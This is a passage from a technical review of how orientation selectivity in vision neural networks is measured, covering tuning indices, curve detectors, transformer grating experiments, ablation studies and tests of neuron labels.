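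Both indices are zero for the last neuron in the table, even though its activation changes tenfold with angle. It responds to vertical and horizontal stripes but hardly to diagonal ones, much like a neuron with a plaid filter. One remedy is to break the tuning curve into waves. Truong and Hasson (2025), in *Improved Robustness and Functional Localization in Topographic CNNs through Weight Similarity*, showed networks a narrow wedge in 36 positions around a full circle and found which wave was strongest in each neuron's responses. One cycle per turn means the neuron prefers a single direction, and two cycles fit ordinary orientation tuning. The neuron in the last row would show four cycles.

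Tariq, Tursun and colleagues (2018), in *Why Are Deep Representations Good Perceptual Quality Features?*, used another score, the sum of the squared differences between the peak response and the response at each angle. For the worked example it is 0.36 + 0.81 + 0.36 = 1.53. Doubling every response quadruples this score but leaves the other two indices unchanged, so it ranks strongly active neurons above weakly active ones with equally sharp tuning. Tariq and colleagues found that neurons with high scores were better at predicting how people judge image quality. However, they multiplied the orientation score by a score for sensitivity to stripe spacing, so the result doesn't show the effect of orientation tuning alone.

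### Goodfellow's invariance score

A neuron can also be interesting because its activation does not change when the image does. Goodfellow, Le and colleagues (2009), in *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks*, wanted to measure this without rewarding neurons that are simply always active. Their method has four steps:

1. Set a threshold for each neuron so that about 1 per cent of random stimuli push it over. A neuron above its threshold is "firing", and this 1 per cent is its global firing rate, $G$.
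2. Find stimuli that excite the neuron almost as much as possible.
3. Transform those stimuli, for example by rotating them, and record the share of the transformed versions on which the neuron still fires. This is the local firing rate, $L$.
4. Divide to get the invariance score, $S=L/G$.

When $G$ is 0.01, a neuron scores 100 if it fires on every transformed stimulus and 1 if it fires on them as often as on random stimuli.

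The grating tests started from a neuron's best grating and changed only its phase or only its angle. A high score on the angle test means little orientation selectivity, because the neuron kept firing as the angle changed. The other tests used video filmed at 60 frames a second. They took an image patch that excited the neuron and checked whether the neuron kept firing on the same spot up to five frames earlier or later. Separate videos showed sideways movement, rotation in the image plane, and objects turning in depth.

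Across 378 single-layer autoencoders, the scores for changing a grating's phase agreed well with the scores for sideways movement in video. Goodfellow and colleagues did not find as close a match for rotation. They had rotated the camera by hand, which added other movements and may well explain the difference. But their result leaves open whether a neuron's tolerance of rotated gratings predicts its tolerance of rotated scenes, the most important question for someone using gratings to study orientation.

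They tested depth on two kinds of network. The table gives the results for a convolutional deep belief network with two layers, each ending in pooling.

| Test | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Grating phase | 68.7 | 95.3 |
| Grating angle | 52.3 | 77.8 |
| Video, sideways movement | 15.2 | 23.0 |
| Video, turning in depth | 10.7 | 19.3 |

Invariance rose on every test, most steeply for rotation in depth. Some of the rise on the video tests could come from larger receptive fields. They grow from 11 to 31 pixels across, so the same camera movement shifts the image by a smaller fraction of the field.

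Stacked autoencoders, which have no pooling, improved much less over three layers. The team retrained the best network of each depth 100 times, which gave very strong statistical evidence of an improvement, but the improvement was small compared with the effect of choosing the right sparsity and limits on the weights. The deeper networks were slightly less tolerant of sideways movement and more tolerant of rotation. Goodfellow and colleagues stated the result more strongly in the abstract for the conference proceedings, writing that deep autoencoders become invariant to "increasingly complex image transformations" with depth.

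### Curve detectors in InceptionV1

The initial sorting of InceptionV1's early neurons left open whether its curve detectors really detect curves. A 2020 follow-up examined ten of these neurons in the network's fifth layer. Curves were a good test case because they are easy to draw and only slightly more complex than edges, and the existence of edge detectors was already widely accepted.

The researchers first took photographs that excited the neurons, rotated them, and plotted each neuron's activation against the angle. Each curve had a single bump, roughly the shape of a bell curve, around the neuron's preferred angle. As one neuron's activation died away, another's rose, so that together the ten covered the full circle, though with a few gaps. Neurons that respond to curves at two different angles help to fill those gaps. (The angles run to 360° here because a curve that bulges upwards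 looks different from one that bulges downwards.)

Rotating a photograph doesn't separate its other properties, so the researchers also drew curves from scratch and varied the angle and curvature independently. Some drawings produced surprisingly strong activations, 24 standard deviations above the neuron's average on photographs. The drawings that activated the neuron most had about the same angle and curvature as its synthesised image.

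The neurons responded to a wide range of curvatures, and to a wider range of angles for tight curves than for shallow ones. This is expected, because a tight curve contains edges at many angles, and a full circle contains them all. Changing the colour of the curves or filling them in made little difference, which supported the impression from photographs that the neurons' responses don't depend on colour or brightness.

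The neurons also responded to straight edges within a narrow band of angles, so they might respond to any shape with an edge in the right direction. To test this, the researchers drew corners and rounded them off step by step. A corner activated the neurons somewhat when either of its arms lined up with the preferred curve, and the strongest activation increased with every step towards a smooth arc. This is good evidence that the neurons respond to curvature as well as to edge angle.

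The tuning was less regular at a finer scale, where some changes in angle or curvature that a person could barely see changed the activation by several standard deviations. A bell-shaped tuning curve therefore describes the neuron's behavior fairly well over tens of degrees, but it doesn't reliably predict the effect of a tiny rotation.

The researchers also examined one of the ten neurons on ordinary photographs. It was active at about 11 per cent of image positions, and activations became exponentially rarer as they grew stronger. One researcher sorted more than 800 image patches by eye, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and unrelated images. Nearly all the strongest activations came from curves. But when each level of activation is weighted by how often it occurs, curves and imperfect curves together accounted for only 55 per cent of the neuron's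 total output.

The researchers attributed much of the remainder to labelling errors, because pictures of what had activated the neuron showed faint curves that the labeller had missed. That is plausible, but those pictures came from the neuron's own input weights, which favour curves, so they aren't an independent check on the labels.

### Rotated objects and the inferotemporal cortex

To measure orientation tuning in later stages of the visual system, physiologists rotate whole objects instead of gratings. Tripp (2016), in *Similarities and differences between stimulus tuning in the inferotemporal visual cortex*, tested AlexNet and VGG-16 in the same way. The inferotemporal cortex is a late stage of the primate visual system and important for recognising objects, so he compared it with the last three layers of each network.

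Most cells in the inferotemporal cortex respond most strongly to an object at one angle, with a roughly bell-shaped tuning curve around it. Most of the network curves had several peaks, both when Tripp rotated pictures of a staple, a shoe, a car and a banana in the image plane and when he turned three-dimensional models about a vertical axis. Some neurons in AlexNet's third-last layer did have narrow, bell-shaped tuning for a bent-wire object, but with two peaks, which Tripp suggests may come from training on mirrored copies of the images. Networks and cells were much more similar in the range of object sizes their neurons responded to.

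Tripp used a small sample, plotting the first ten neurons in a layer to have a peak activation above 2 and comparing them with example cells redrawn from earlier publications. The comparison also concerns the pose of whole objects, so it doesn't contradict the simpler tuning in early layers. A shoe has many edges at many angles, and a neuron fed by edge detectors could easily respond at several rotations for different reasons.

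### Orientation maps in topographic networks

In the visual cortex, neighbouring cells tend to prefer similar angles. An ordinary convolutional layer has no equivalent arrangement, because it applies every filter at every position. In *End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation* (2023), Lu, Doerig and colleagues built networks whose units sit on a two-dimensional sheet and learn their own weights at each position. They trained these networks with the usual penalty for misclassifying photographs and a second penalty for differences between the weights of neighbouring units.

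They then presented gratings at various angles and phases to the first layer, and coloured each unit by the angle it responded to most strongly. The colours changed smoothly across the sheet, as they do in maps of the primate cortex. Untrained networks and networks trained without the neighbour penalty had no such map.

The smoothness is unsurprising, since units with similar weights must have similar best angles. The penalty doesn't explain why best angles varied more near the centre of the image than towards the edges, and nothing else in the design favours the centre. Lu and colleagues suggest that the middle of a photograph usually matters most for naming the object in it. When they removed half the units in the varied regions, accuracy fell to 58 per cent of its original level, compared with 91 per cent after the same removal in the uniform regions. However, the object is usually in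 the varied regions, so those units may have mattered because of their position rather than their variety of best angles.

A map of best angles doesn't show how selective the units are. Every unit has a best angle unless it responds equally to all angles, and a barely tuned unit gets as bright a colour as a sharply tuned one.

### Gratings shown to vision transformers

In *IRIS*, Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough grating experiment on vision transformers so far. They showed 720 gratings (36 angles, four phases and five spacings) to transformers trained in several ways, and recorded activity at nine depths.

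The first difficulty is deciding what to count as a neuron. A transformer would work equally well with suitable mixtures of the numbers it holds for each patch, so there is no reason to expect any single number to mean anything. Mohan and colleagues therefore mostly counted features of sparse autoencoders, 2,048 at each depth. They counted ordinary neurons in only one network, OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, which they followed through training.

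To decide which units were selective, they computed the vector index at each unit's most selective spacing, then shuffled the angle labels many times and recomputed it. A unit counted as selective if fewer than 5 per cent of the shuffles gave an index at least as high. They also used the most selective spacing for each shuffle, so that choosing the spacing couldn't by itself make a unit pass.

This test detects faint selectivity as well as strong selectivity. Network activations usually change smoothly with angle, and even a shallow smooth curve will nearly always score higher than a shuffled one. Mohan and colleagues also subtracted each unit's lowest response before computing the index. Adding 10 to all four responses in the worked example makes them vary little in relative terms and lowers the ordinary vector index from 0.47 to 0.02, but the index with subtraction stays at 0.6. Their counts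 are best read as the share of units whose activation depends on angle in an orderly way, a much weaker criterion than an index above 0.5.

*Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (2026), which uses gratings to test models of the mouse visual cortex, averages over spacings instead of picking one as Mohan and colleagues do. A unit whose best angle changes with the spacing could look sharply tuned by their method but hardly tuned after averaging.

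In most of the transformers, selective units were most common in the early layers and became rarer in later ones. AIMv2, which learns by predicting an image piece by piece, lost them earliest, while MAE, which learns by filling in hidden patches, kept the most in its later layers. Tuning curves typically fell to half their height at 15° to 40° from the peak, which is also typical of the primary visual cortex.

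OpenCLIP had orientation-selective neurons even before training, as expected if any lopsided set of random weights responds most strongly to one orientation. Training increased their number in the early and middle layers and reduced it in the deep ones. The early layers reached their final state quickly, while the deep layers kept losing selectivity.

Even where selective units were lost, a simple linear formula could recover a grating's angle from the activity. This held at every depth of every network, with the formula explaining more than 95 per cent of the variation. The deep layers apparently still represent angle, but the representation is spread across many units and mixed with other information.

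Mohan and colleagues conclude that the training method matters more than the data or the architecture. That is a strong conclusion to draw from one network per method at each size. They varied the training data separately, but only among networks trained to match images with captions.

### Stimuli outside the chosen set

Gratings can differ in angle alone, so responses to them establish that early neurons have graded, repeatable orientation selectivity. But the experimenter chose to vary the angle, and a neuron tuned to it may respond far more strongly to something that was not tested.

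In *"Artiphysiology" reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018) tested AlexNet for a kind of shape tuning found in V4, a middle stage of the primate visual cortex. Many V4 cells respond to a particular curvature at a particular place on an object's outline, such as a sharp point at the upper left. The team showed AlexNet the 362 simple shapes that physiologists had used to establish this in monkeys. They fitted the responses of each AlexNet neuron with a model that combines two bell-shaped tuning curves, one for curvature and one for its position around the outline.

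The model fitted many neurons well. For one in the second layer, the correlation between the model's predictions and the neuron's responses was 0.78, about as high as for well-fitted V4 cells. According to the fit, this neuron preferred a sharp point at the upper left, and the eight shapes that excited it most all had such a point. Training mattered, since only about 14 per cent of neurons in an untrained network had correlations above 0.5, and none came near the best correlations in the trained network.

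The second-layer neuron failed the next test, in which the team moved the shapes 13 pixels to the left. The shapes still excited it strongly on average, but its ranking of them was almost unrelated to the earlier one. V4 cells largely keep their preferences when shapes move. In AlexNet, only the last four layers matched or approached the typical V4 cell in this respect.

Photographs then showed that the neuron was orientation-selective. Lines at one angle excited it most, and texture running roughly at right angles to them suppressed it. Shapes with a sharp point at the upper left had excited it because they happen to have long edges running towards that point. Someone who tested only the shapes would have seen a good fit and wrongly labelled the neuron as selective for such points.

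In deeper layers, the shapes captured even less of what activates the neurons. Pospisil and colleagues took the ten neurons in each layer that most resembled V4 cells and compared the photograph and the shape that activated each one most. On average, the photograph produced about twice the activation in layers 2 to 4, four to five times in the first two fully connected layers, and more than eight times in the output layer. Some of this gap must come from searching 50,000 photographs and only 362 shapes, but those numbers were the same for every layer, so they can't easily explain why the gap widened. The team suspects that the deep neurons respond to outlines together with texture, colour and background.

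InceptionV1's curve detectors also respond to small lines sticking out at right angles to the curve, like the teeth of a comb. The researchers noticed this preference, which plain drawn curves don't reveal, in synthesised images. In the next layer, a neuron that seemed to detect upward-facing curves puzzlingly responded at two other orientations as well. The photographs that activated it showed the tops of cups and pans, seen from an angle.

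## Changing the training images and removing neurons

A grating experiment can show that a neuron is selective for orientation, but not that the network uses that selectivity. The tuning curve would be the same if the second layer gave the neuron's activations almost no weight, or if the contributions of several neurons cancelled out.

To find out more, researchers have to change the training images or the network itself. Altering the images shows whether the tuning depends on them, and removing a neuron from a trained network shows whether that network relies on it. Replacing the neuron with a simpler part tests whether the researchers' description of it includes what the later layers depend on.

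### Rotated training images

Photographs contain more vertical and horizontal edges than diagonal ones, and people and many animals notice small tilts best near those two angles. Henderson and Serences (2021), in *Biased orientation representations can be explained by experience with nonuniform training set statistics*, tested whether training on such images is enough to give a network the same bias. They made three versions of ImageNet's 1.3 million training images, rotated by 0°, 22.5° and 45°, and trained four copies of VGG-16 on each version. If the bias came from the photographs, it would rotate with them instead of staying at vertical and horizontal in every network, as a bias from the square pixel grid would.

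Rotating a square photograph also rotates its frame, so the researchers faded every image to grey towards a circular border. They also left out the mirrored copies usually added to the training set, because mirroring reverses the direction of a 22.5° tilt.

For the test images, they filtered photographs so that each contained only a narrow band of orientations, and randomised the phase. There were 48 images for each of 180 angles. They counted every position of a filter as a separate unit and calculated how precisely each layer codes orientation, using the Fisher information

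$$F(\theta)=\sum_i\frac{f_i'(\theta)^2}{v_i(\theta)}$$

where $f_i'$ is the slope of unit $i$'s tuning curve and $v_i$ is the variance of its activation across images with the same angle. A unit therefore contributes most where its tuning curve is steep and nothing at the peak. The tuning curve of the 3×3 edge filter is cos φ, so its squared slope is 0 for a vertical edge, 0.03 at a tilt of 10° and 0.5 at 45°. If the variance is the same everywhere, this vertical-edge detector is worst at telling whether a vertical edge is slightly tilted.

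In a standard VGG-16, the information in the deep layers peaked about 5° to either side of vertical and horizontal. Many units in these layers had narrow tuning curves centred exactly on vertical or horizontal, which explains the double peak. The networks trained on rotated images showed the same pattern, turned by the amount of the rotation. Their most common preferred angles and the angles with the narrowest tuning also shifted. This is strong evidence that the images cause the bias, because the pixel grid and the network design were the same throughout.

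The evidence is much weaker for the first layer. The bias was consistently larger than in untrained networks only from about the fifth convolutional layer onwards. But the test images consisted mostly of coarse patterns, to which VGG-16's small early filters are not very sensitive. When Henderson and Serences showed the standard network fine gratings, many first-layer units preferred vertical or horizontal orientations. They acknowledge that the apparent growth of the bias with depth may depend on the stimuli. The standard network had learned from upright photographs, so its first-layer preferences could come from either the photographs or the grid.

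*Efficient neural codes naturally emerge through gradient descent learning* reports a similar pattern in three networks trained on ImageNet, so the bias isn't unique to VGG-16. It measures how much a layer's response changes when the angle changes slightly, without dividing by the variance.

Henderson and Serences also looked for signs that the bias helps with classification. The bias was already pronounced after 50,000 of 400,000 training steps, before accuracy had levelled off, which they take as consistent with a useful role. This is weak evidence, since a network might learn the most common orientations early whether or not this helps it classify images. The overall bias also peaked at around 100,000 steps and then declined.

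### Training on a single image

In *A critical analysis of self-supervision* (2020), Yuki Asano, Christian Rupprecht and Andrea Vedaldi changed the number of training images instead. They made a large training set by cropping and distorting a single picture, and trained networks on it with three methods that need no category labels. They then froze each layer and trained a linear classifier on its activations to recognise ImageNet's categories.

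The first few layers did about as well on this test as layers trained on millions of photographs, but the deeper layers did not. So the early filters seem to need plenty of edges and textures, which one busy picture can provide, rather than a variety of objects. This fits sparse coding, which learns oriented patterns from small patches rather than whole objects.

However, the linear classifier measures what information a layer makes available, not how selective its neurons are. A layer of plaid filters might do as well as a layer of plain gratings. The experiment therefore shows that training on one image can produce useful early layers, but it is only indirect evidence that such training can produce orientation-selective neurons.

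### Removing orientation-selective neurons

Jumpei Ukita ran the most direct test of whether networks use orientation-selective neurons. He submitted the work to ICLR 2019 and later published a version in the journal *Neural Networks*. In a seven-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 and a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, he scored each neuron's orientation selectivity, then ablated neurons by setting their activations to zero and measured how much accuracy the network lost on new images.

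Leavitt and Morcos (2020) summarise the two main results in *Selectivity considered harmful*. Orientation selectivity was associated with better accuracy on new images, and ablating highly selective neurons did more damage than ablating weakly selective ones. Both results applied particularly to the lower layers, where selectivity rose during training as the networks improved. Ukita attributed at least part of the damage to the higher layers becoming less tolerant of shifts in the image once the selective neurons below them were removed.

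The correlation alone would be weak evidence, because many things change together as a network improves. The ablations are better evidence, although strongly and weakly selective neurons may also differ in other ways, such as how active they are. For example, a large negative bias makes a neuron both more selective and less active. Zeroing a neuron that is usually near zero changes little, whatever its tuning, so differences in activity could skew the comparison in either direction.

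How much a first-layer neuron matters also depends on how the network was trained. *Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction*, a 2025 study, compares ordinary training with a "biomimetic" regime modelled on infant vision, in which blurred, colourless images come before sharp, coloured ones. It removed first-layer neurons in order of their sensitivity to colour or to fine detail. In results from five training runs, the biomimetic networks depended more than the ordinary ones on neurons with low colour sensitivity and on neurons tuned to coarse patterns. Because neurons with similar tuning differed in importance between the two kinds of network, a tuning curve alone would not have predicted the damage from removing a neuron, even in the first layer.

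### Class selectivity

A better-known series of experiments seems to contradict Ukita. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, examined class selectivity, meaning how much more active a neuron is for one category of image than for the others. Their index has the same form as the preferred-minus-orthogonal index for gratings:

$$\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{-\max}}$$

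Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the neuron's mean activation for the category that activates it most, and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its mean activation for all other categories. Both means use activations averaged over all positions in each image.

They then removed neurons one at a time and measured the effect on the network's errors. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, a neuron's class selectivity was almost uncorrelated with the damage from removing it (0.095). In networks trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective neurons tended to do less damage. This negative correlation came mostly from the early layers and was absent in the later ones.

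This doesn't contradict Ukita, because a neuron can have high orientation selectivity and almost no class selectivity. Suppose a vertical-edge detector has a mean activation of 2.0 on fire engines, its best category, and 1.6 on everything else. Its class selectivity is 0.4/3.6 = 0.11, however sharply it is tuned to gratings, because nearly all photographs contain vertical edges. An early neuron with high class selectivity must respond to something common in one category and rare elsewhere, such as an unusual colour. Such a neuron may well matter less overall than an edge detector. Morcos and colleagues write that their results might extend to selectivity for simpler features, since a category is a very abstract feature, but they did not test any.

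Morcos and colleagues also compared setting a neuron's activation to zero with setting it to its average. Zeroing a neuron can do damage even if the neuron carries no information. If its activation is always 5, the next layer will have learned biases that account for the 5, so zeroing it throws off that layer's sums. Using the average should avoid this, but they found that it did more damage than zeroing. This may be because many neurons are inactive for most inputs, so a constant average usually gives the next layer a false signal.

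The damage from removing neurons also depends on the network. Morcos and colleagues trained some networks on images with shuffled category labels, which the networks could only memorise. As neurons were removed, these networks lost accuracy faster than networks trained on correct labels. Among 200 networks with the same design and correct labels, the five that did best on new images also withstood ablation better than the five that did worst. An ablation result from a single network may therefore depend as much on how that network was trained as on the kind of neuron removed.

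Overall accuracy can hide damage to particular categories. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) reports that some neurons are important for a few categories each. As a control, it applied a random rotation to the activations and removed the resulting directions, each a mixture of many neurons. The original neurons were more specialised than these mixtures, but the difference in their effect on overall accuracy was small. Leavitt and Morcos add that the category that suffered wasn't always the one the neuron was selective for, and that gains in other categories could offset the loss.

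Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues (2020), in *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks*, found that removing some of a network's selective neurons can even improve its performance slightly. They removed these neurons from a fully connected layer near the output, so their result has little bearing on edge detectors.

### Redundant neurons

Leavitt and Morcos object to single-neuron ablation because several neurons may do the same job. Suppose two first-layer neurons each have an activation of 3 for a vertical edge, and the next layer signals an edge whenever their sum exceeds 2. Removing either neuron lowers the sum from 6 to 3, so the next layer still signals the edge. It stops only if both are removed. Someone who ablated one neuron at a time would conclude that neither mattered and, wrongly, that the network did not use vertical edges.

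This may well happen in early layers, where many filters resemble each other. *Understanding the Importance of Single Directions via Representative Substitution* (2018) argues that easily interpreted neurons in the first few layers are individually unimportant because other filters can replace them. If so, Ukita's result is more impressive, because redundancy should have reduced the damage. A neuron with no measurable effect on its own may also still belong to a group the network needs.

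Removing groups of neurons avoids part of the problem. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* silenced face-selective neurons, which respond more to faces than to other things. Recognition fell more when these neurons had been more active, with a correlation of about −0.6 between their activation and the change in performance. Silencing the face-selective neurons in the first five layers also reduced the sixth layer's response to faces much more than its response to other images, which is good evidence that similarly tuned neurons in different layers are connected.

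In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) divided the neurons in each layer of AlexNet into 16 equal groups according to their selectivity for a category and their overall activity, and did this for 50 categories. They zeroed one group at a time and counted how many places the correct category dropped in the network's ranking. Zeroing the neurons that were both most selective and most active generally caused by far the largest drop. Zeroing selective but less active neurons had little effect, so averaging over all selective neurons, as earlier studies had done, could easily hide the effect of the most active ones.

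The same pattern appeared in three other networks, although in two of them other groups mattered too. The size of the effect varied widely. Removing the most selective and active group from AlexNet's third convolutional layer lowered bookcases by nearly 300 places, while juncos, a kind of small bird, never dropped by more than 60 in any layer. Hayne and colleagues warn that selectivity for simple features may work differently, so the result doesn't settle the outcome of Ukita's experiment. But it suggests refining that experiment by comparing strongly and weakly tuned neurons with similar levels of activity, to find out how much orientation tuning itself matters.

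### Training with selectivity penalised or rewarded

Even a perfect ablation has another limitation. A network trained with a neuron in place may depend on it although it could have learned to do without it, much as a chair with four legs may fall over when it loses one, although people also make stable chairs with three. Leavitt and Morcos therefore intervened during training. They minimised

$$\text{loss}=\text{classification loss}-\alpha\,\overline{SI}$$

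where $\overline{SI}$ is the network's average class selectivity, taken first within each layer and then across layers. A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it.

They trained ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, 20 times for each value of α. With α = 0, which is ordinary training, average selectivity was 0.35 and accuracy was 51.6 per cent. With α = −1, selectivity fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.6 per cent. With α = −3, selectivity was about a third of its original value and accuracy was no worse than under ordinary training. Rewarding selectivity with a positive α lowered accuracy even at the smallest value they tried, and at α = 5 accuracy fell to about 25 per cent.

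A network might lower the penalty without losing selectivity by spreading it over several neurons. For example, instead of one neuron that responds to cats and another that responds to dogs, it could have two neurons that each respond to both in different proportions, and later layers could still separate cats from dogs. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this by searching for the weighted combination of neurons with the highest class selectivity. That maximum also fell as the penalty grew, so the penalty had evidently removed much of the selectivity instead of spreading it across neurons. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the maximum hardly changed.

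Restricting the penalty to the first three layers gave similar results. But even there, the penalty would have had little direct effect on orientation tuning, since the vertical-edge detector, with a class selectivity of 0.11, has little to penalise. Leavitt and Morcos describe orientation selectivity as far less abstract than class selectivity, and take Ukita's work to show that some kinds of selectivity do matter. The equivalent experiment for orientation would show the network gratings during training and penalise the vector index of its early neurons. If accuracy stayed the same, orientation-selective neurons would be unnecessary, even though networks learn and use them.

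### Transferring and replacing early layers

*How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014), by Jason Yosinski, Jeff Clune and colleagues, tested whether an early layer is useful outside the network it came from. The researchers split ImageNet's 1,000 categories at random into two halves and trained a network on each. They then copied the first few layers of one network into a new one, froze them, and trained the remaining layers on the half that the first network had not been trained on.

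A new network with one or two copied layers was about as accurate as one trained entirely on its own categories. Copying more layers reduced accuracy, increasingly so from the fourth layer onwards. Some of this loss appeared even when the copied layers came from a network trained on the same half, because neighbouring layers had adapted to each other during training and freezing one set made that match hard to recover.

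So the early filters don't depend on the particular categories. This agrees with the single-image experiment and with the oriented filters that people had already seen in many networks. But Yosinski and colleagues moved whole layers, including the colour-contrast neurons and any neurons that nobody could name, so their experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the orientation-selective neurons. Both halves were also ordinary photographs, so the result might not hold for X-rays.

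A harder test is to replace the learned first layer with a formula. Joel Dapello, Tiago Marques and colleagues did this in 2020 with VOneNet, which begins with a model of the primary visual cortex. The model applies a fixed bank of Gabor filters, with angles, sizes and spacings based on recordings from monkeys, followed by the nonlinearities of simple and complex cells and some random noise. The later layers are those of an ordinary network and are trained in the usual way. For ResNet-50, accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from roughly 76 to 72 per cent, while the network became much more resistant to small pixel changes chosen to cause errors.

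Most of the accuracy therefore doesn't require learned first-layer filters. The networks whose early layers could learn only Gabor functions had already suggested this, but training could still choose the angles and spacings in those networks, whereas VOneNet's filters are completely fixed. The four-point loss might mean that learned filters contain something useful that Gabor functions lack, but the noise and the other design changes could also have contributed. Since the later layers learned with the Gabor bank in place, the result doesn't show that one could insert the bank into a trained ResNet-50 without retraining.

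Gabor filters alone are also not enough to recognize objects well. *Object recognition in primates* (2024) used a model of simple or complex cells, followed by a linear classifier, to separate faces from other objects. The model did better than one with the round receptive fields of the lateral geniculate body, but much worse than a modern network. Which filters mattered depended on the images. The two sets of filters tuned to the coarsest patterns were enough for upright faces of constant size on a grey background, but they became less useful as the size, angle and background varied. An ablation on simple images could therefore be a poor guide to which orientation-selective neurons matter in ordinary photographs.

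*Curve Circuits*, published in 2021 by Nick Cammarata and colleagues, explains how InceptionV1 builds its curve detectors, whose tuning researchers had already measured with drawn curves. The team traced the weights from the first layer up to these neurons. Each curve detector is built from a chain of simpler detectors, with positive weights for edges and lines that follow the curve at each position and negative weights for those at the wrong angle. To replace the curve detectors, the team set the weights of an artificial network by hand according to these rules, without any training, and its neurons responded to curves in much the same way.

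This is a stricter test of an explanation than looking at pictures, because a mistaken account of the wiring would probably have produced neurons with the wrong tuning. But replacement neurons with similar tuning may not preserve the network's accuracy. The original neurons also respond to comb-like patterns, for instance, and later layers may use those responses. The strongest evidence is a replacement that leaves the rest of the trained network working as before.

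### Suppressing image cues

Researchers can also remove a property from the images without changing the network. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) did this for shape, texture and colour in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. Earlier experiments had combined the shape of one object with the texture of another and recorded which object the network named. Burgert and colleagues argue that those experiments show which cue the network follows when cues conflict, whereas the accuracy lost when a cue is removed shows how much the network relies on it.

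They used 800 photographs from 16 broad categories. To suppress texture, they applied a filter that smooths surfaces but largely preserves strong edges. To suppress shape, they cut each image into a grid of squares and shuffled the squares, using a 3×3 grid for global shape and a 6×6 grid for local shape. The table shows the share of its original accuracy that each network kept, with human viewers for comparison.

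| Viewer | Texture suppressed | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, basic training | 80% | 83% | 28% |
| ResNet50, modern training | – | – | 62% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | – | – | 65% |
| People | – | – | 76% |

Shuffling leaves most edges intact, so the drop to 28 per cent doesn't show that the network depends heavily on edges. A 224-pixel image cut into a 6×6 grid has squares about 37 pixels wide, and ResNet50's first-layer filters cover only 7×7 pixels. About three-quarters of filter positions lie entirely within one square, where the activations are the same as before but in a different place. Shuffling even adds vertical and horizontal edges at the seams. It removes the original arrangement of edges over distances of more than about 37 pixels.

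The texture result is more informative about edges. The ResNet50 with basic training kept 80 per cent of its accuracy when fine surface detail was smoothed away, so the remaining outlines and strong edges must have carried much of the information it needed. This result may overstate the network's robustness, because Burgert and colleagues chose mostly photographs that another ResNet50 had classified very confidently.

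The two ResNet50s have the same design, but modern training more than doubled the accuracy that remained after the shuffling. Older ablation findings about which early neurons a network needs may therefore not hold for the same kind of network trained today.

### Agreement with the observational evidence

For early layers, the interventions mostly support earlier conclusions from inspecting filters and showing gratings. Ukita's ablations indicate that networks use their orientation-selective neurons, and VOneNet shows that the Gabor description captures most of the first-layer information that later layers use. The interventions also show that a clearly tuned neuron isn't necessarily important. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018), a review, concludes from the work on class selectivity that important neurons are just as likely to have ambiguous tuning as clear tuning.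 Researchers who choose neurons because their exciting images are easy to name may therefore be leaving out much of what the network relies on.

The two kinds of evidence differ most over deep layers. Mohan and colleagues could recover a grating's angle from the activity at every depth of their vision transformers with a linear formula. This does not show that the deep layers use orientation, because a linear formula can find information that the rest of the network doesn't use. Hayne and colleagues tested the same kind of inference for image categories by training linear classifiers on groups of neurons and comparing the classifiers' accuracy with the damage from ablation. For example, classifiers trained on neurons that were strongly selective against a category identified that category very well, yet removing those neurons had no effect on the network's own ability to identify it. To show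 that a deep layer uses orientation, researchers would have to remove the directions that carry the angle and find that the network then makes more mistakes.

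## Tests of the labels given to neurons

Suppose someone labels a neuron "vertical edge" because the nine image patches that activate it most all contain a vertical edge. To test the label, a colleague runs 1,000 new patches through the network and counts the neuron as firing whenever its activation exceeds a threshold.

| Patches | Neuron fires | Neuron doesn't fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a vertical edge | 90 | 10 | 100 |
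| Without one | 300 | 600 | 900 |

Recall is the share of vertical-edge patches on which the neuron fires, here 90/100 = 0.90. Precision is the share of firings that come from vertical edges, here 90/390 = 0.23, so taking each firing to mean a vertical edge would be wrong more than three times out of four. The top nine patches do not show this, because the 300 other patches may all excite the neuron moderately, as diagonal edges do with the 3×3 filter.

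Precision and recall depend on the firing threshold as well as the label. If a higher threshold left 50 firings on vertical edges and 10 on other patches, recall would fall to 0.50 and precision would rise to 0.83. Precision also depends on how common vertical edges are in the collection. If 500 of the 1,000 patches were vertical edges and the firing rates stayed the same, precision would be 0.73. The false-positive rate, the share of other patches on which the neuron fires, would stay at its original 0.33 (300/900). When Zhou and colleagues asked online workers to name neurons, they measured precision only among the 60 images that activated each neuron most strongly, where it is likely to be highest.

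### Error margins

Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024), in *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, measured false positives for the 64 neurons in the last hidden layer of a scene-recognition network. They had already labelled these neurons automatically, choosing from about two million categories derived from Wikipedia. They searched Google Images for each label and recorded how often a neuron fired on pictures that matched its label and on pictures that didn't. They call the percentage of non-matching pictures on which the neuron fired the label's error margin.

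| Label | Neurons that must all fire | Matching pictures, any activation | Non-matching pictures, any activation | Non-matching pictures, above 40% of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central reservation | 43 | 95.5% | 85.0% | 19.7% |
| Buffet | 62 | 83.6% | 32.7% | 3.7% |
| Skyscraper | 54 | 98.7% | 70.4% | 7.1% |
| Skyscraper | 22, 54 and 63 | 95.4% | 29.1% | 0.2% |

Neuron 43 fires on nearly all pictures of central reservations (the strip between a road's carriageways), but also on most other pictures. Its label is informative only when its activation is high. Requiring three skyscraper neurons to fire together removes more than half of neuron 54's false positives and hardly affects recall, so the group provides information that no single label does.

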